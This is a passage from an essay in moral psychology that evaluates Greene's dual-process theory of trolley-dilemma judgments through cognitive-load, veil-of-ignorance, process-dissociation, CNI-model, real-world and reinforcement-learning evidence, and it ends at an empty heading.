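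De Neys and his colleagues propose instead that people have several intuitions at once, some favouring the rule against harm and others the greater good. Zucchelli, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual Process model*, describe how this works for reasoning in general. The strongest intuition provides the first answer, and deliberation is more likely to overturn it when its rivals are close in strength. If people keep their first answer, they may use deliberation to justify it.

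On this view, load can push answers in either direction, and Zheng and colleagues set out to show this. They gave 102 university students four dilemmas while the students remembered easy or difficult patterns of dots. In the usual version of each dilemma, the student decided whether to act, for instance by pulling a lever to divert a trolley. In the other version, a friend was about to pull the lever and the student decided whether to stop him, so the student could save the five people by doing nothing.

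| Load | Sacrifice requires acting | Sacrifice requires letting someone else act |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 57% utilitarian | 75% utilitarian |
| High | 71% utilitarian | 70% utilitarian |

When the students had to act, the heavier load made them more utilitarian, the reverse of Greene's prediction. Zheng and colleagues suggest that students who could concentrate were less willing to act because they thought about their own responsibility for the death, and that load interfered with this thought. In the other version, where students had less responsibility to worry about, load made no significant difference.

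In a second study, 100 students had to decide whether to sacrifice a member of their own family. They favoured the group in 50 percent of decisions under high load and 34 percent under low load.

These results should not carry too much weight. The 14-point difference in the first study was only just significant, and Rehren's larger collection gives no reason to expect that load generally makes people more utilitarian. The experiment used the switch case, which should set off little alarm, so it is a poor test of what happens when people have to resist a strong alarm. The explanation can also fit an increase, a decrease or no change at all if researchers judge the strength of the competing intuitions only after seeing the answers. Zheng and colleagues made their predictions beforehand but did not measure the strengths separately.

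The experiment does illustrate that deliberation can raise objections to the sacrifice. Greene's definition of reasoning allows this, but his prediction for these experiments requires the stronger assumption that most people who are given time will use it to count lives.

### Do the two answers need different kinds of thinking?

Jonathan Baron and colleagues (2012) dropped the difference between the two answers altogether. In *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times*, they treat dilemmas like the questions in an ability test. Each dilemma has a difficulty *d*, which measures how hard it is to approve of the sacrifice, and each person has a tendency *a* to approve. In the usual form of this model, the probability that the person approves is

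P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)).

When a person's ability *a* equals a dilemma's difficulty *d*, the probability of a yes is 50 percent. It is 88 percent when *a* is greater by 2 and 12 percent when *a* is smaller by 2. Baron and colleagues applied the model to five sets of data and found that people took longest to answer, whether they said yes or no, when their ability matched the dilemma's difficulty. People are slow because the choice is close for them, not because they are overriding an intuition. High ability is not better than low ability, since the researchers could equally well have defined it as the tendency to refuse.

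This account explains why habitual utilitarians approve quickly and other people slowly, and does so more simply than Greene, who had to add a further process. It doesn't explain why the task of spotting the digit 5 slowed only the utilitarian answers in 2008, since a distraction should delay both answers if they are symmetric. That result is the strongest experimental evidence for two distinct processes, but it came from only 82 students.

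Greene no longer claims that moral judgment is a contest between a fast process and a slow one, so he can accept that people quickly think of saving more lives. This version of the theory is consistent with the two-response experiments. But it no longer includes the prediction that made cognitive load and time pressure good tests, and it gives people less reason to expect a better verdict just because they took longer to reach it.

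### Reasoning behind a veil of ignorance

A prompt to "think carefully" leaves people free to think about anything, including reasons for their first answer. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Karen Huang, Greene and Max Bazerman instead asked people to consider what they would want if they did not know which of the people affected they would be. Philosophers and economists use this device, called the veil of ignorance, to encourage impartiality.

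In the footbridge case, six people are at risk: the five on the track and the man on the bridge. The participant imagines having an equal chance of being any one of them. Her chance of being killed is then five in six if nobody pushes the man and one in six if somebody does. She says what she would want in that position, then answers the ordinary question of whether pushing the man is morally acceptable.

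Across seven experiments with 6,261 participants, people who had first reasoned in this way gave more utilitarian answers than people who had not. The effect appeared in the footbridge case, in a medical dilemma, in a choice about how self-driving cars should treat their passengers, and in a decision about which of two charities would receive a real donation. The researchers found that the effect was not explained by anchoring (the pull of an earlier answer on a later one), practice with probabilities, or merely taking other people's perspectives.

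This is much stronger evidence for the influence of reasoning than the experiment with tricky arithmetic. The samples were larger, and the researchers could identify the thought that changed people's answers. The finding also fits Greene's account of how groups with different moralities might settle a dispute, since people who disagree about rights may still accept a procedure that ignores whose side they are on.

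The procedure isn't neutral between moral theories, though. A person who wants to survive and has an equal chance of being anyone has reason to choose the option that saves the most lives. The economist John Harsanyi used this equal chance to argue for utilitarianism. Rawls, who made the veil famous, did not let people behind it assume that the chances were equal, and he thought they would choose principles that protect whoever ends up worst off. On the footbridge, somebody dies whatever the participant chooses, so Rawls's version would not clearly favour the push. A deontologist may add that the man on the bridge knows who he is, and that his right not to be pushed is supposed to protect him even when the odds favour pushing him.

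## What a "utilitarian" answer measures

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers gave people a dilemma and counted a yes as utilitarian. Greene applies that label to the verdict, whatever the judge's reasons. This is harmless unless researchers infer reasons from the verdict, as they must when they test his theory. A researcher who finds that people with time to think approve of the push more often wants to conclude that they reasoned more about the lives at stake. But a yes alone can't establish that, since a person may accept the sacrifice because she deliberates well or because she feels little aversion to causing harm (Patil et al., 2021).

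### Three assumptions behind the labels

Quinlan and Cohen argue that anyone who infers how people reasoned from their verdicts has to make three assumptions. The exclusivity assumption is that people judge a dilemma only by weighing consequences or by following a rule against harm, and never by guessing or by asking what a good person would do. The prescriptive assumption is that weighing consequences always leads people to accept the sacrifice and following the rule always leads them to refuse it. The infallibility assumption is that nobody makes mistakes, such as meaning to choose the best outcome but picking the other option.

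If half of a group would throw the switch and half would not, the usual conclusion is that half weighed consequences and half followed a rule. Without the exclusivity assumption, they might all have answered at random. Without the infallibility assumption, they might all have been trying to save the most lives and failing half the time. Without the prescriptive assumption, either kind of thinking could lead to either answer, so the split would not show how anyone thought.

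Their argument is sound for a single split, but most of the evidence for Greene's theory comes from comparing groups, and a comparison can still show a difference when some people answer by mistake. Suppose that in a group of 100, 60 people aim to save the most lives and 40 aim to avoid harming anyone, and that one in ten of each mistakenly picks the answer that doesn't match their aim. Then 58 people approve. If a distraction makes 20 people switch from saving the most lives to avoiding harm, 42 approve. The errors reduce the measured difference from 20 people to 16 but don't hide it.

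Errors distort the results more if the distraction causes them. If it changes nobody's intended answer but raises the error rate from one in ten to three in ten, approval falls from 58 to 54 percent. A researcher could then report that distraction weakens utilitarian reasoning when it has only made people careless. Such errors always push a result towards 50 percent, which is about where Suter and Hertwig's hurried students ended up on the dilemmas that involved harm as a means. Their answers to other dilemmas hardly changed, which is some evidence against guessing.

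Quinlan and Cohen prefer a single-process theory, which they call psychological value theory. In it, a person compares how valuable the two options seem, an impression that fluctuates from moment to moment, and gathers evidence until one option is clearly ahead. She therefore decides quickly when the values are far apart and slowly when they are close. They explain the reluctance to push as a bias towards doing nothing, which changes how much evidence she needs before she acts. They report that the theory accounts for over 90 percent of the variation in their data. It makes more exact predictions than Greene's theory, but it does not explain why the bias is stronger for pushing a man than for throwing a switch. Greene's emotional alarm would be one possible explanation.

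### Process dissociation: two versions of each story

Researchers can avoid some of these assumptions by writing stories in which different motives lead to different patterns of answers. In *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, Conway and Gawronski (2013) adapted process dissociation, a method from memory research. They paired dilemmas in which harming someone serves the greater good with versions in which it does not. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) used 20 dilemmas of this kind in *Effects of Money on Utilitarian and Deontological Inclinations in Moral Judgments*. They mention a doctor who could fight a deadly epidemic with a vaccine whose side effects will kill some people. In a matching version, the disease might be no worse than a cold.

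Someone who weighs consequences should accept the vaccine for the deadly epidemic and reject it for the cold. Someone who refuses to cause harm should reject it in both cases, and someone who does neither will accept it in both.

Let *U* be the probability that a person answers according to the consequences. Let *D* be the probability that she rejects the harm anyway when she does not answer according to the consequences. If the harm doesn't serve the greater good, both tendencies lead her to reject it:

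P(reject, no greater good) = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*.

If the harm does serve the greater good, only her aversion to harm leads her to reject it:

P(reject, greater good) = (1 − *U*)*D*.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *U*, and dividing the rejection rate for harms that serve the greater good by (1 − *U*) gives *D*. If a person rejects 90 percent of harms that don't serve the greater good and 54 percent of harms that do, then *U* = 0.90 − 0.54 = 0.36, and *D* = 0.54 / 0.64 ≈ 0.84.

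Another person might also reject 54 percent of the harms that serve the greater good but only 60 percent of those that don't, giving a *U* of 0.06 and a *D* of 0.57. Both people accept 46 percent of ordinary sacrifices, so they would look equally utilitarian in a standard survey. But whether a death achieves anything has little effect on the answers of the person with the lower scores, who accepts it fairly often either way.

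Conway and Gawronski found that a distracting task lowered *U* and left *D* unchanged, although the pooled effect in later studies of this type was small and uncertain. Encouraging participants to empathize with the victim raised *D* and left *U* unchanged. Greene's theory predicts both results. The method also allows both tendencies to be strong in the same person, as the theory requires, whereas counting yes answers treats them as opposites.

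By 2020, however, Conway had changed his mind about this kind of evidence. In a conference abstract, *The Dual Process Model Is Dead; Long Live the Dual Process Model*, Conway (2020) summarized five process-dissociation studies with 1,527 participants and concluded that they contradicted the original "hard" version of the theory but that a "soft" version was still partly correct.

The scores are also sensitive to small changes. If the person in the first example had rejected 80 percent of the pointless harms instead of 90 percent, *U* would fall from 0.36 to 0.26 and *D* from 0.84 to 0.73. Because a chance slip in one kind of story changes both scores, researchers need many dilemmas per person, or a large group, before they can trust a difference in either score.

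### The CNI model: norms, consequences and doing nothing

In both versions of each story, rejecting the harm means doing nothing. A person who dislikes acting in any situation would therefore get a high *D* without caring about moral rules. In 2017 Gawronski, Conway and three colleagues addressed this with the CNI model, which separately measures sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to moral norms (*N*) and a general preference for inaction (*I*).

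Gawronski, Conway and colleagues added stories in which acting prevents harm. A norm against killing rules out acting when the action kills somebody, and a norm in favour of saving lives requires acting when the action rescues somebody. In *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (2020), they defend the model against its critics and argue that a judgment counts as utilitarian only if it changes with the consequences. By that standard, a person who would turn the trolley whether it saved five lives or one is not making a utilitarian judgment.

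The arithmetic is like that of process dissociation with one more step. Suppose *C* = 0.25, *N* = 0.40 and *I* = 0.60. In 25 percent of cases, people answer according to the consequences. In 40 percent of the remaining cases, or 30 percent of the total, they follow the norm. In the last 45 percent they do neither. They choose inaction in 60 percent of those cases and action in the other 40 percent, or 18 percent of the total.

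| What the action does | Benefits greater than costs? | Consequences favour | Norm favours | People who act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes harm | Yes | Acting | Not acting | 25 + 18 = 43% |
| Causes harm | No | Not acting | Not acting | 18% |
| Prevents harm | Yes | Acting | Acting | 25 + 30 + 18 = 73% |
| Prevents harm | No | Not acting | Acting | 30 + 18 = 48% |

A researcher works backward from the percentages to *C*, *N* and *I*. The footbridge case corresponds to the 43 percent in the top row. Many combinations of the three numbers would produce that figure, and the other rows narrow them down.

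In 2020, Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin argued that a bias against action may be what makes people refuse to harm, rather than a nuisance to subtract. When they asked participants which answer a moral rule favoured in some of the stories, many disagreed with how Gawronski's team had classified those stories. Gawronski and colleagues concede that *I* may partly reflect an aversion to causing harm, but reply that the model describes only patterns in people's answers, not the mental processes behind them. This is a good defence of the model, but it makes the model less useful to Greene, because on this reading a high *C* doesn't show that anybody deliberated, and a high *N* doesn't show that anybody felt an alarm.

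Quinlan and Cohen argue that both methods keep the three assumptions. The researcher still decides in advance which answer belongs to which kind of thinking. The equations also can't represent a person who tries to weigh the consequences and gets it wrong, because they count every unexpected answer as a sign that she wasn't weighing them. The CNI model allows for three possible influences instead of two, but no others.

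Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) tested parts of this charge in *Norm conflicts and morality*. They object that the CNI model leaves no room for feeling torn. In the example above, people are undecided in 45 percent of cases, both when the norm and the consequences conflict and when they don't. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer let participants skip a dilemma if they could not decide, and participants skipped more often when the norm and the consequences conflicted. In an experiment with 1,013 people, participants who were encouraged to skip did so in about 13 percent of the conflicting dilemmas, compared with 2 percent for those who were discouraged. Participants also reported feeling more torn in the conflicting dilemmas.

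In a new version of the model, a person can feel the pull of both consequences and moral norms at once, and either settle the conflict or fail to. This version fitted the answers better than the older ones, so the all-or-nothing assumption was a flaw, but one that researchers can correct. It also suits Greene's picture of competing responses better than the original CNI model, in which consequences automatically decide the answer whenever a person considers them.

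Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer also checked the labels with a separate task. Participants read an exchange between two fictional people, one defending the utilitarian answer and the other the deontological one, and decided which deserved to be paid. Of 787 participants, 54 percent consistently sided with the deontologist and 22 percent with the utilitarian. Those who sided with the utilitarian had higher *C* scores and lower *N* scores on the dilemmas, so the labels do track views that people will defend. But 10 percent sided with the deontologist when the death was a means and with the utilitarian when it was a side effect, and another 14 percent had no strong leaning. A choice between two theories therefore poorly describes the moral outlook of about a quarter of participants, which makes the exclusivity assumption doubtful.

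### Sacrificing others and caring about everyone

Saving five by killing one is only a small part of what utilitarians recommend. They also call for equal concern for everyone, which may require people to give much of their income to strangers. Kahane and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, tested whether people who approve of sacrifices in dilemmas also have this wider concern. They asked about giving money to people in poor countries, favouring compatriots over distant strangers, and identifying with all of humanity.

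People who approved of more sacrifices showed no more of this concern, and on some measures they showed less. They also tended to score higher on psychopathic traits and to agree more with egoism, the view that people should pursue, or always do pursue, their own interests. Egoists and utilitarians both reject many conventional moral rules, though for opposite reasons. In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, an essay from the same year, Kahane adds that ordinary people accept a sacrifice more readily when they would gain from it, and that their answers depend on whether the victims are foreigners or compatriots, strangers or family. Someone who counted every life equally would not make these distinctions.

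In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018), Kahane and colleagues therefore split utilitarian thinking into two dimensions. Instrumental harm is the willingness to harm some people for the sake of others, and impartial beneficence is concern for everyone's welfare without favouring oneself or one's own group. They also cite research on people who have given a kidney to a stranger, an unusually clear case of impartial concern. These donors have a larger right amygdala than other people and are better at recognizing fear in faces, while people with psychopathic traits tend to have a smaller amygdala and to be worse at recognizing fear. So the feelings that Greene thinks stop people from pushing the man may also help make people generous towards strangers.

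Conway, Greene and two colleagues replied in 2018. Greene's label "utilitarian" doesn't depend on motive, so a selfish person who approved of the push did not contradict their account. They also reported that philosophers who describe themselves as utilitarians or consequentialists are especially likely to endorse the sacrifices, which makes it hard to argue that the dilemmas are unrelated to utilitarianism.

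Their strongest evidence came from process dissociation. When they simply counted answers, they found many of the same links with antisocial traits as Kahane's team had. But when they estimated the two tendencies separately, antisocial people had a lower *D* but not a higher *U*. Conway had reached the same conclusion in his doctoral thesis, *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*, about people who scored high on psychopathy and on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others. These people accept more sacrifices because they mind harming others less, not because they care more about outcomes.

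This reply counters the claim that utilitarian answers merely reflect a callous character, but it doesn't show that people with a high *U* care about everyone. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer used their own data to compare three explanations for why people approve of sacrifices: a general concern for the greater good, antisocial tendencies, and a wish to minimize harm that doesn't extend to helping distant strangers. The third fitted best. Among people who sided with the utilitarian, those with more psychopathic traits had lower *C* scores, which counts against the antisocial explanation. But these participants were less likely than the small altruistic group to think that people have a duty to make sacrifices for strangers. When a version of the switch case let them give up their own life instead, they preferred to sacrifice somebody else.

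People with less admirable motives can also have a high *U*. In a study of 488 people, Zheng and colleagues found that those who loved money more had higher *U* scores and lower *D* scores. They attribute the higher *U* to a greater tendency to deliberate. Someone used to comparing costs and benefits for profit may also compare them in a dilemma, without any special concern for the people whose lives are at stake.

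This is a modest problem for Greene's description of the mind, which requires only a conflict between an aversion to harm and a calculation that favours saving more lives. It matters more for his hope that manual mode can bring opposing groups together, because people would have to give everyone equal weight, including strangers and opponents, and willingness to push a man off a bridge is weak evidence that they do.

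### Asking people how they decided

Cheung and colleagues ask people how they made a decision immediately after they make it, instead of inferring this from their answers. The Decision Process Scale has 12 questions, each answered from 0 to 100, which measure how far a person relied on rules, cost-benefit reasoning, intuition and deliberation. The researchers tried the scale on six realistic dilemmas. In one, a soldier in the Second World War can attack an enemy outpost and probably kill civilians nearby, but may shorten the war. In another, a surgeon can give a donated heart to the older patient who is next on the waiting list or to a younger one who is more likely to survive. Following the rule means refusing to act in the soldier's case but acting in the surgeon's, by giving the heart to the next patient, so a general reluctance to act isn't mistaken for respect for rules.

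Statistical analysis showed that the four kinds of question measure separate things. In a study of 380 people, reliance on cost-benefit reasoning correlated with deliberation (0.68), as Greene would expect, but also with intuition (0.37). Reliance on rules had almost no correlation with deliberation (−0.03), and people who said they had followed a rule were less likely to say they had trusted their gut (−0.31). These results fit poorly with a theory in which the typical rule-based verdict begins as a gut reaction and the typical cost-benefit verdict begins as reasoning.

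When Cheung and colleagues used all the scores together to predict people's choices, only reliance on rules and on cost-benefit reasoning helped, while reliance on intuition or deliberation added nothing. A person's choice depends on what she thinks about, but it is less clear that it depends on how quickly she thinks.

These results depend on people's reports about their own minds, which Greene has good reason to distrust. Someone who felt an alarm first and then found a rule to justify it might sincerely report having followed the rule. The wording of the questions also makes some of the correlations more likely. One question about deliberation asks how far people considered the anticipated consequences of their decision, and one about cost-benefit reasoning asks how far they based their choice on those consequences. A person who agrees with one will usually agree with the other, so part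 of the 0.68 correlation probably comes from the wording. The negative link between rules and intuition is harder to explain this way.

### Real mice, real shocks and virtual bridges

All these methods use imaginary dilemmas. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave participants what looked like a real one. Each person stood in a laboratory in front of two cages wired to an electroshock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. The experimenter said that the five would get a painful but harmless shock in 20 seconds unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine did not actually shock any mice. Other participants read a description of the same choice and said what they would do.

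In the laboratory, 16 percent of participants let the five mice take the shock, compared with 34 percent of those who only imagined the choice. Neither people's earlier answers to ten or so trolley-style dilemmas nor questionnaires on their personality and moral views predicted who would press the button. But according to the British Psychological Society's *Psychology's favourite moral thought experiment doesn't predict real-world behaviour*, people who had preferred utilitarian answers pressed the button faster, if they pressed it, and felt less doubt and discomfort.

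Greene and Dillon Plunkett objected in a commentary that Bostyn's team had overlooked evidence and misunderstood what trolley dilemmas do best. They see the dilemmas as tools for finding out how people think, not for predicting what each person will do. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2019) stood by their conclusion that people respond differently to real dilemmas. Both sides have a point. Artificial dilemmas can be informative, just as a psychologist can learn about vision from an illusion that nobody meets in everyday life. But anyone who calls a person a utilitarian because of her trolley answers is predicting how she will act, and that prediction failed in the mouse experiment.

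The experiment is a weak test of Greene's theory. Pressing a button to divert a shock resembles the switch case, in which he expects little alarm, and people may care less about a mouse's rights than about a person's. Quinlan and Cohen offer another explanation of the difference between 16 and 34 percent, which is that being in the room may have made people readier to act without changing how they reasoned.

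Bostyn's team has since run a closer test, in which participants decided which people would receive painful but medically safe electric shocks. This time, answers to ordinary hypothetical dilemmas predicted, to some extent, what participants chose. The earlier test may therefore have failed to find this partly because the victims were mice.

Nobody can run a real footbridge experiment, but researchers can put people on a simulated bridge in virtual reality. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, reviewed 29 papers on such work. People are usually readier to push the man in a headset than to approve of it on paper:

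| Experiment | Participants | Push in virtual reality | Approve in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, first study of a pair | 40 | 70% | 20% |
| Footbridge, second study of the pair | 62 | 63% | 10% |
| Footbridge, separate groups | 107 | 43% | 31% |

The gap varies widely and is smallest in the largest of these experiments. It is still surprising under Greene's theory, because seeing the man and pushing him should trigger a stronger emotional alarm than reading about him does. Conway and Gawronski had found that making a harm more vivid in a story increased people's aversion to it. One possible explanation is that virtual reality makes the five people on the track vivid too. Another is that players expect to do something in a simulation and have less reason to hold back because they know nobody will die.

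Personal force also seems to matter less on the virtual bridge. In one of the reviewed experiments, 53 percent of participants sacrificed the man by pushing him and 55 percent by making a gesture. In a follow-up, the figure was 64 percent for both. Participants who were more emotionally aroused were less likely to sacrifice one person in one trolley experiment and more likely in another. These experiments are mostly small, and they often compare what people do in virtual reality with what they judge acceptable on paper, which changes both the medium and the question. They give reason to doubt that a written answer about the footbridge shows what a person would do there, but they can't establish what that person would do on a real footbridge.

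### Doctors and public health professionals

Greene has his own evidence that answers to dilemmas are related to life outside the laboratory. In *Moral Tribes* (pp. 129–131), he describes how he, Ransohoff and Wikler compared doctors with public health professionals. The researchers expected the public health professionals to be more utilitarian, because they try to improve the health of whole populations, while doctors mostly look after particular patients.

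In one study, public health professionals gave more utilitarian answers than doctors did, both in trolley-style cases and in more realistic dilemmas about healthcare. They were also more utilitarian than ordinary people, whose answers resembled the doctors'. Greene takes this as evidence that they were using manual mode, since their work requires them to think explicitly about the greater good. One of them commented that a utilitarian approach seemed the fairest in such extreme situations.

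The comparison shows that trolley answers vary with occupation, which suggests that they aren't meaningless. But it can't show why they vary. Public health may attract people who already think in this way, or it may teach them to. Years of practice could also have made weighing populations against individuals automatic. The doctors may have been reasoning too, since one objected to deciding for people capable of deciding for themselves.

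The difference may not extend to every profession that deals with emergencies or to what people do under pressure. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment in which 60 people, some from helping professions and some not, faced the footbridge case on paper and in virtual reality. The professionals' choices did not differ significantly from the others' in either setting, but the professionals were less aroused and felt less regret.

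## Where the comparison with a camera fails

Most differences between a brain and a camera are no problem for Greene, because his advice doesn't depend on them. He advises people to trust their gut reactions about familiar problems and to reason about unfamiliar ones. This makes sense if gut reactions can't adjust to a new situation on the spot, reasoning can, and people have some way of telling whether a situation is familiar.

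### Presets that go on learning

A manufacturer fixes a camera's presets in the factory, but people's intuitions change throughout their lives. Greene's learner driver, for example, acquires a new automatic setting within a few years. In 2017, Greene acknowledged that the analogy is potentially misleading on this point. He took up an anonymous reviewer's suggestion of a "smart" camera, which adjusts its presets according to which photos its owner keeps or deletes.

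Whether this harms his argument depends on how the learning works. Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, and Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, independently proposed an account that Greene has largely adopted. Their account uses a distinction from computer science between model-based and model-free learning, which van Honk and colleagues later used to explain their patients' refusals.

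A model-based learner, who predicts what each action would lead to, can change her mind as soon as she hears that something has changed. But looking ahead takes effort, which grows quickly with the number of possible steps.

A model-free learner attaches a value to each action in each situation, without looking ahead, and adjusts it when the result is better or worse than expected. In Cushman's example, someone expects 1.3 from an action, gets 2.0 and raises the value to 1.5. The learner only has to keep track of how good the results have been, not what they were. Values can also spread backwards, because a move that leads to a good position becomes attractive in itself. An animal can learn a whole route through a maze as a chain of moves that each feel right, without knowing where the route goes.

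Psychologists distinguish model-free from model-based learning by making a reward worthless. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it loses interest, and then return it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing, as a model-free learner would, and under others it stops, so rats seem to learn in both ways. The philosopher Peter Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, gives a human example. He always flips the light switch at the top of his cellar stairs, even when he is going down to replace the dead bulb.

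### The footbridge in numbers

Suppose a girl sometimes shoves other children, and the result (tears and a scolding) is always worth −3 to her. The value she gives to shoving starts at 0 and moves three tenths of the way towards −3 after each shove. It falls to −0.9 after the first shove, −1.5 after the second, −2.0 after the third and −2.9 after the tenth. Nobody has ever been hurt when she threw a switch, so the value of that action stays at 0.

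As an adult she considers the trolley cases. When she looks ahead, she counts each death as −0.5.

| | Do nothing | Push the man | Throw the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the expected outcome | −2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Learned value of the action | 0 | −2.9 | 0 |
| Total | −2.5 | −3.4 | −0.5 |

Crockett describes models that add up such values and turn the totals into the probability of each choice. If *A* is the total for acting and *N* the total for doing nothing, the usual formula is

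P(act) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*A* − *N*)).

The woman would throw the switch with a probability of 88 percent and push the man with a probability of 29 percent. I made up these numbers to come close to the 87 and 31 percent in Greene's survey, so the match isn't evidence for the model. But they show how someone can prefer the outcome of pushing just as much as she prefers the outcome of throwing the switch, and still refuse to push.

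Telling her that the push will save five people changes only her view of the outcome. The learned value stays at −2.9, because it reflects what shoving has led to in the past. She can learn from the footbridge only after she has acted. If she pushed the man and the rescue of the five felt like a reward of +2, the learned value would rise to −1.4, and next time she would push with a probability of about 65 percent.

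Greene's main answer to the objection that intuitions change through learning is to distinguish flexibility in forming an intuition from flexibility in using it. A person can override her horror at the thought of pushing someone off the footbridge, but she can't make it disappear by noticing that this case is different. On this view, the camera's fixed presets are a flaw in the analogy, but the argument still holds because it requires only that an intuition be inflexible when someone has to decide.

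### How good is the evidence for learned aversions?

Cushman reports that he and two colleagues asked people how upset they would feel doing harmless things that look violent, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and seeing people get hurt, such as a football player breaking a leg. People who disliked the violent-looking actions were more likely to reject sacrifices in dilemmas like the footbridge, even when two years passed between the two sets of questions. Dislike of the harmful outcomes predicted their judgments weakly or not at all. This fits the idea that the objection to pushing starts with the action.

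Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, raises three objections to the reinforcement learning account. People learn to dislike many actions, such as touching a hot stove, without thinking them wrong. The account predicts that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgments, but there is little evidence that they do. And it can explain why intention matters only by adding assumptions that lack support.

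The second objection is the most serious, because the worked example depends on the girl's childhood. Cushman suggested a related test. If people dislike pushing because it is a typical way of hurting someone, they should object less to an unusual push, such as one with the buttocks, even if the force is the same. Under Greene's personal force account, they should object to both equally.

The account is also why Greene now finds the word "module" misleading in his modular myopia hypothesis. The mechanism is probably the general system that controls habits. He says the important point for ethics is that this system is blind to side effects, not that a special moral device exists.

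Cushman and Crockett explain the blindness differently. Cushman suggests that people attach values to steps in a plan as well as to movements. The step "harm a person" has usually led to bad results, and it is part of the plan on the footbridge but not at the switch, where the step is "divert the trolley". Crockett suggests that people reflexively stop following a branch of possible consequences when it reaches something awful. If they give half weight to everything on that branch, saving five people and losing one is worth (5 − 1)/2 = 2 when the rescue depends on the death, but 5 − 1/2 = 4.5 when the death is on a separate branch.

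Both explanations predict more resistance whenever a plan works only by involving the victim. They therefore do not easily explain Greene's collision alarm case, in which 86 percent approved even though the plan works only if the man is hit.

### Railton's well-informed intuitions

Railton thinks that Greene underrates intuition. In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), he argues that the brain's emotional system is a flexible learning system rather than a set of fixed responses that situations trigger. Greene retells Railton's main example, in which a fictional defence lawyer has presented overwhelming evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. She drops her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. She couldn't have explained the feeling at first, but it drew on her years in court.

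In his 2017 paper, Railton argues that some quick feelings come from a model of the situation. When a rat that knows a maze reaches an important junction, activity in its mental map briefly runs ahead down each path. While the rat rests, activity in the map retraces past routes and also traces short cuts the rat has never taken. If people do something similar, their feeling about the footbridge case may reflect a real feature of it that they can't put into words.

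One reason to doubt that the aversion to pushing the man is just an outdated habit is that it lasts. Someone whose cellar light stayed broken for weeks would stop reaching for the switch, yet philosophers who have thought about trolleys for years still feel that pushing is worse. This is more puzzling if, as Crockett suggests, imagining results can retrain habits. Perhaps imagining the push doesn't weaken the aversion because it also means imagining the man's death.

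The second reason is that people give a different answer in a case with a similar push. You are getting off a crowded bus beside a large man when you see a suicide bomber running for the closing doors. If you push the man into the bomber, both will die on the pavement. If you don't, you and the man will be safe, but the bomb will kill five passengers. In a class of 42 students, 70 percent said they should push and 28 percent said they shouldn't.

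A classroom poll is weak evidence, as Railton admits, and the bus differs from the footbridge in many ways. But the gap between 70 percent and the usual response to the footbridge is large, and it isn't predicted by the simplest version of the theory, in which the alarm responds to pushing someone as a means. Greene replies that the push may still set off an alarm that people override easily in this context. That is possible, and measuring people's bodily reactions to both stories is one way to check.

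Greene says that he and Railton have no fundamental disagreement and differ mainly in emphasis. He accepts that intuitions can be smart, but only if, among other things, the learner has had representative data. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean and badly at ice fishing in Manitoba. Greene's extreme case is the footbridge dilemma, in which an action that nearly always does harm is stipulated to do the most good.

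Reliable intuitions also require good feedback. A rat that loves a food containing a slow, undetectable poison will keep learning to eat it, because its brain rewards the wrong thing. Greene thinks groups often give their members this kind of feedback. A person can learn that doubting climate change, or believing in it, wins approval from the people around her, but this gives her no evidence about the climate. Greene also changes the ending of Railton's story, so that a prosecutor with an even finer feel for the jury could play on its racial fears and convict an innocent man.

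The reply is convincing, though limited. A person can be good at reading others without being right, and Railton himself says that biased experience produces biased intuitions. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* similarly argues that philosophers who appeal to their intuitions must still give reasons to trust them.

Railton has a good example of intuitions improving on a question that divided groups. He suggests that many Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage largely through feeling, as friends, relatives and colleagues came out. Greene finds this plausible but thinks the case is unusual, because gay people are born into families that are hostile to them, while a racist white couple will not unexpectedly have a black child. His advice therefore still applies to most conflicts between groups, though some may end because people gain new experience,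 without anyone reasoning their way out.

### Both modes at once

A camera is in one mode at a time, but as Malik points out in *The Moral Camera*, the two kinds of moral thinking are often in conflict, and people can reason their way to an answer while still feeling that it is wrong. Greene's theory accounts for this conflict better than the camera analogy does, because his explanation of the footbridge case requires both processes to run together, as they do in the Stroop task.

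The processes also help each other. Cushman describes how someone making a sandwich plans in steps, such as getting the cheese and opening the fridge, while habit brings to mind the next step to consider, so she doesn't have to examine every possibility. Habit can also control which rules a person keeps in mind, as when a poker player follows the rule "suppress emotions" during the game and drops it over beers afterwards. Planning can shape habits too, since people adjust their habits after hearing what a rejected option would have brought them.

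Some critics conclude that because the two systems cooperate, dividing the mind in two is a mistake. Cushman defends the division by comparing it to American politics, where Republicans and Democrats overlap, split and strike deals, but nobody could follow events without telling them apart. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that there are only two systems. Crockett describes a third, called Pavlovian, which makes people hold back by reflex when they expect something bad.

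The overlap does create a difficulty for Greene's advice. Turning a camera's dial to manual switches the presets off, but a person who starts to deliberate still feels the alarm. In the worked example, the woman could think for an hour, add up the same values again and refuse to push for the same reason. Greene himself points out that longer deliberation may only produce a compromise between good and bad inputs, and that a strong bad input can dominate it. To do better, the woman would have to know that the −2.9 comes from childhood shoves and decide that it shouldn't count here. Using the manual mode in Greene's sense therefore requires people to understand their own feelings well enough to discount some of them, which is much harder than slowing down.

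### Who turns the dial?

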